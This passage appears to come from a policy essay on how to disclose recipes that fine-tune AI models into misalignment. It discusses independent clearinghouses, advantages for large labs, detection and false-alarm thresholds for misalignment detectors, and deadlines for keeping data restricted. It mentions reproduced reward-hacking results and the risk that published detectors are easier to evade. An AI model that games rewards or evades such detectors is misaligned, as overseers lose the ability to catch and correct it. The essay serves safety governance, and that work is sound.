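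Developers aren't neutral assessors either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks, because successful attacks embarrass them. A company could have the same motive to dismiss a recipe that works on its model, or to impose a confidentiality agreement on whoever reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. A clearinghouse for recipes would also need rules for admitting researchers and a way for them to appeal. Otherwise, it could exclude people who wanted to test an embarrassing claim.

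Large laboratories would gain from most of these designs. As the obvious recipients of early warnings, they would learn new methods before universities did. They can afford security audits, background checks and staff to process reports. Jose and Stastny, the two researchers who reproduced Anthropic's reward-hacking result, might have struggled to meet even the level 3 requirements. Longpre and colleagues concede that their machine-readable format may also favour larger organisations. A clearinghouse could reduce the disadvantage for small teams by arranging reviews for them and including some independent researchers in every early release.

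### When would the wait end?

A detector is the most natural substitute for a patch, but somebody has to decide how accurate it must be. Suppose a company fine-tunes 10,000 models for customers, ten of which were made with a misalignment recipe. A detector that catches 95% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1% of the others would find nine or ten of them, along with about 100 harmless models. That might be good enough if staff could investigate every flagged model, but not if the company rejected flagged models automatically.

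A standard for ending the wait therefore needs a maximum false alarm rate as well as a minimum detection rate. The test models should come from a different team, which has varied the data and started from different base models. Otherwise the detector may only recognise the examples its builders used. The finder shouldn't judge the result alone, since a team that can't publish until its detector passes has a reason to set an easy test.

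The level 3 requirement to publish the defence with the method is also a problem, because a detector that anyone can download is easier to evade. A company could keep its detector private and still let outsiders measure how well it works, but strictly speaking that would break the rule. Starace and colleagues accept that publishing a defence can reveal something useful to attackers, and would rely on outside review and redaction to limit the damage.

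Researchers may never build a good detector, so the wait also needs a deadline. But a deadline puts less pressure on people here than in software. A software vendor that misses one faces embarrassment and angry customers, whereas a university team that fails to build a detector has broken no promise. The main exception is a company that sells fine-tuning, since it controls a service it can protect.

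A finder could immediately publish the finding and advice for avoiding accidental misalignment, while a custodian and a few detector teams work with the full recipe. At the deadline, an independent reviewer could decide whether to release the data, based on how well the detectors worked and whether anyone else had reproduced the method. If the detectors hadn't improved and no one else had reproduced the method, the reviewer could extend the restriction once for a specific piece of work, such as testing a detector on a newer model. Without the limit of one extension, a team could keep promising a better detector for years while the recipe remained with whoever received it first.
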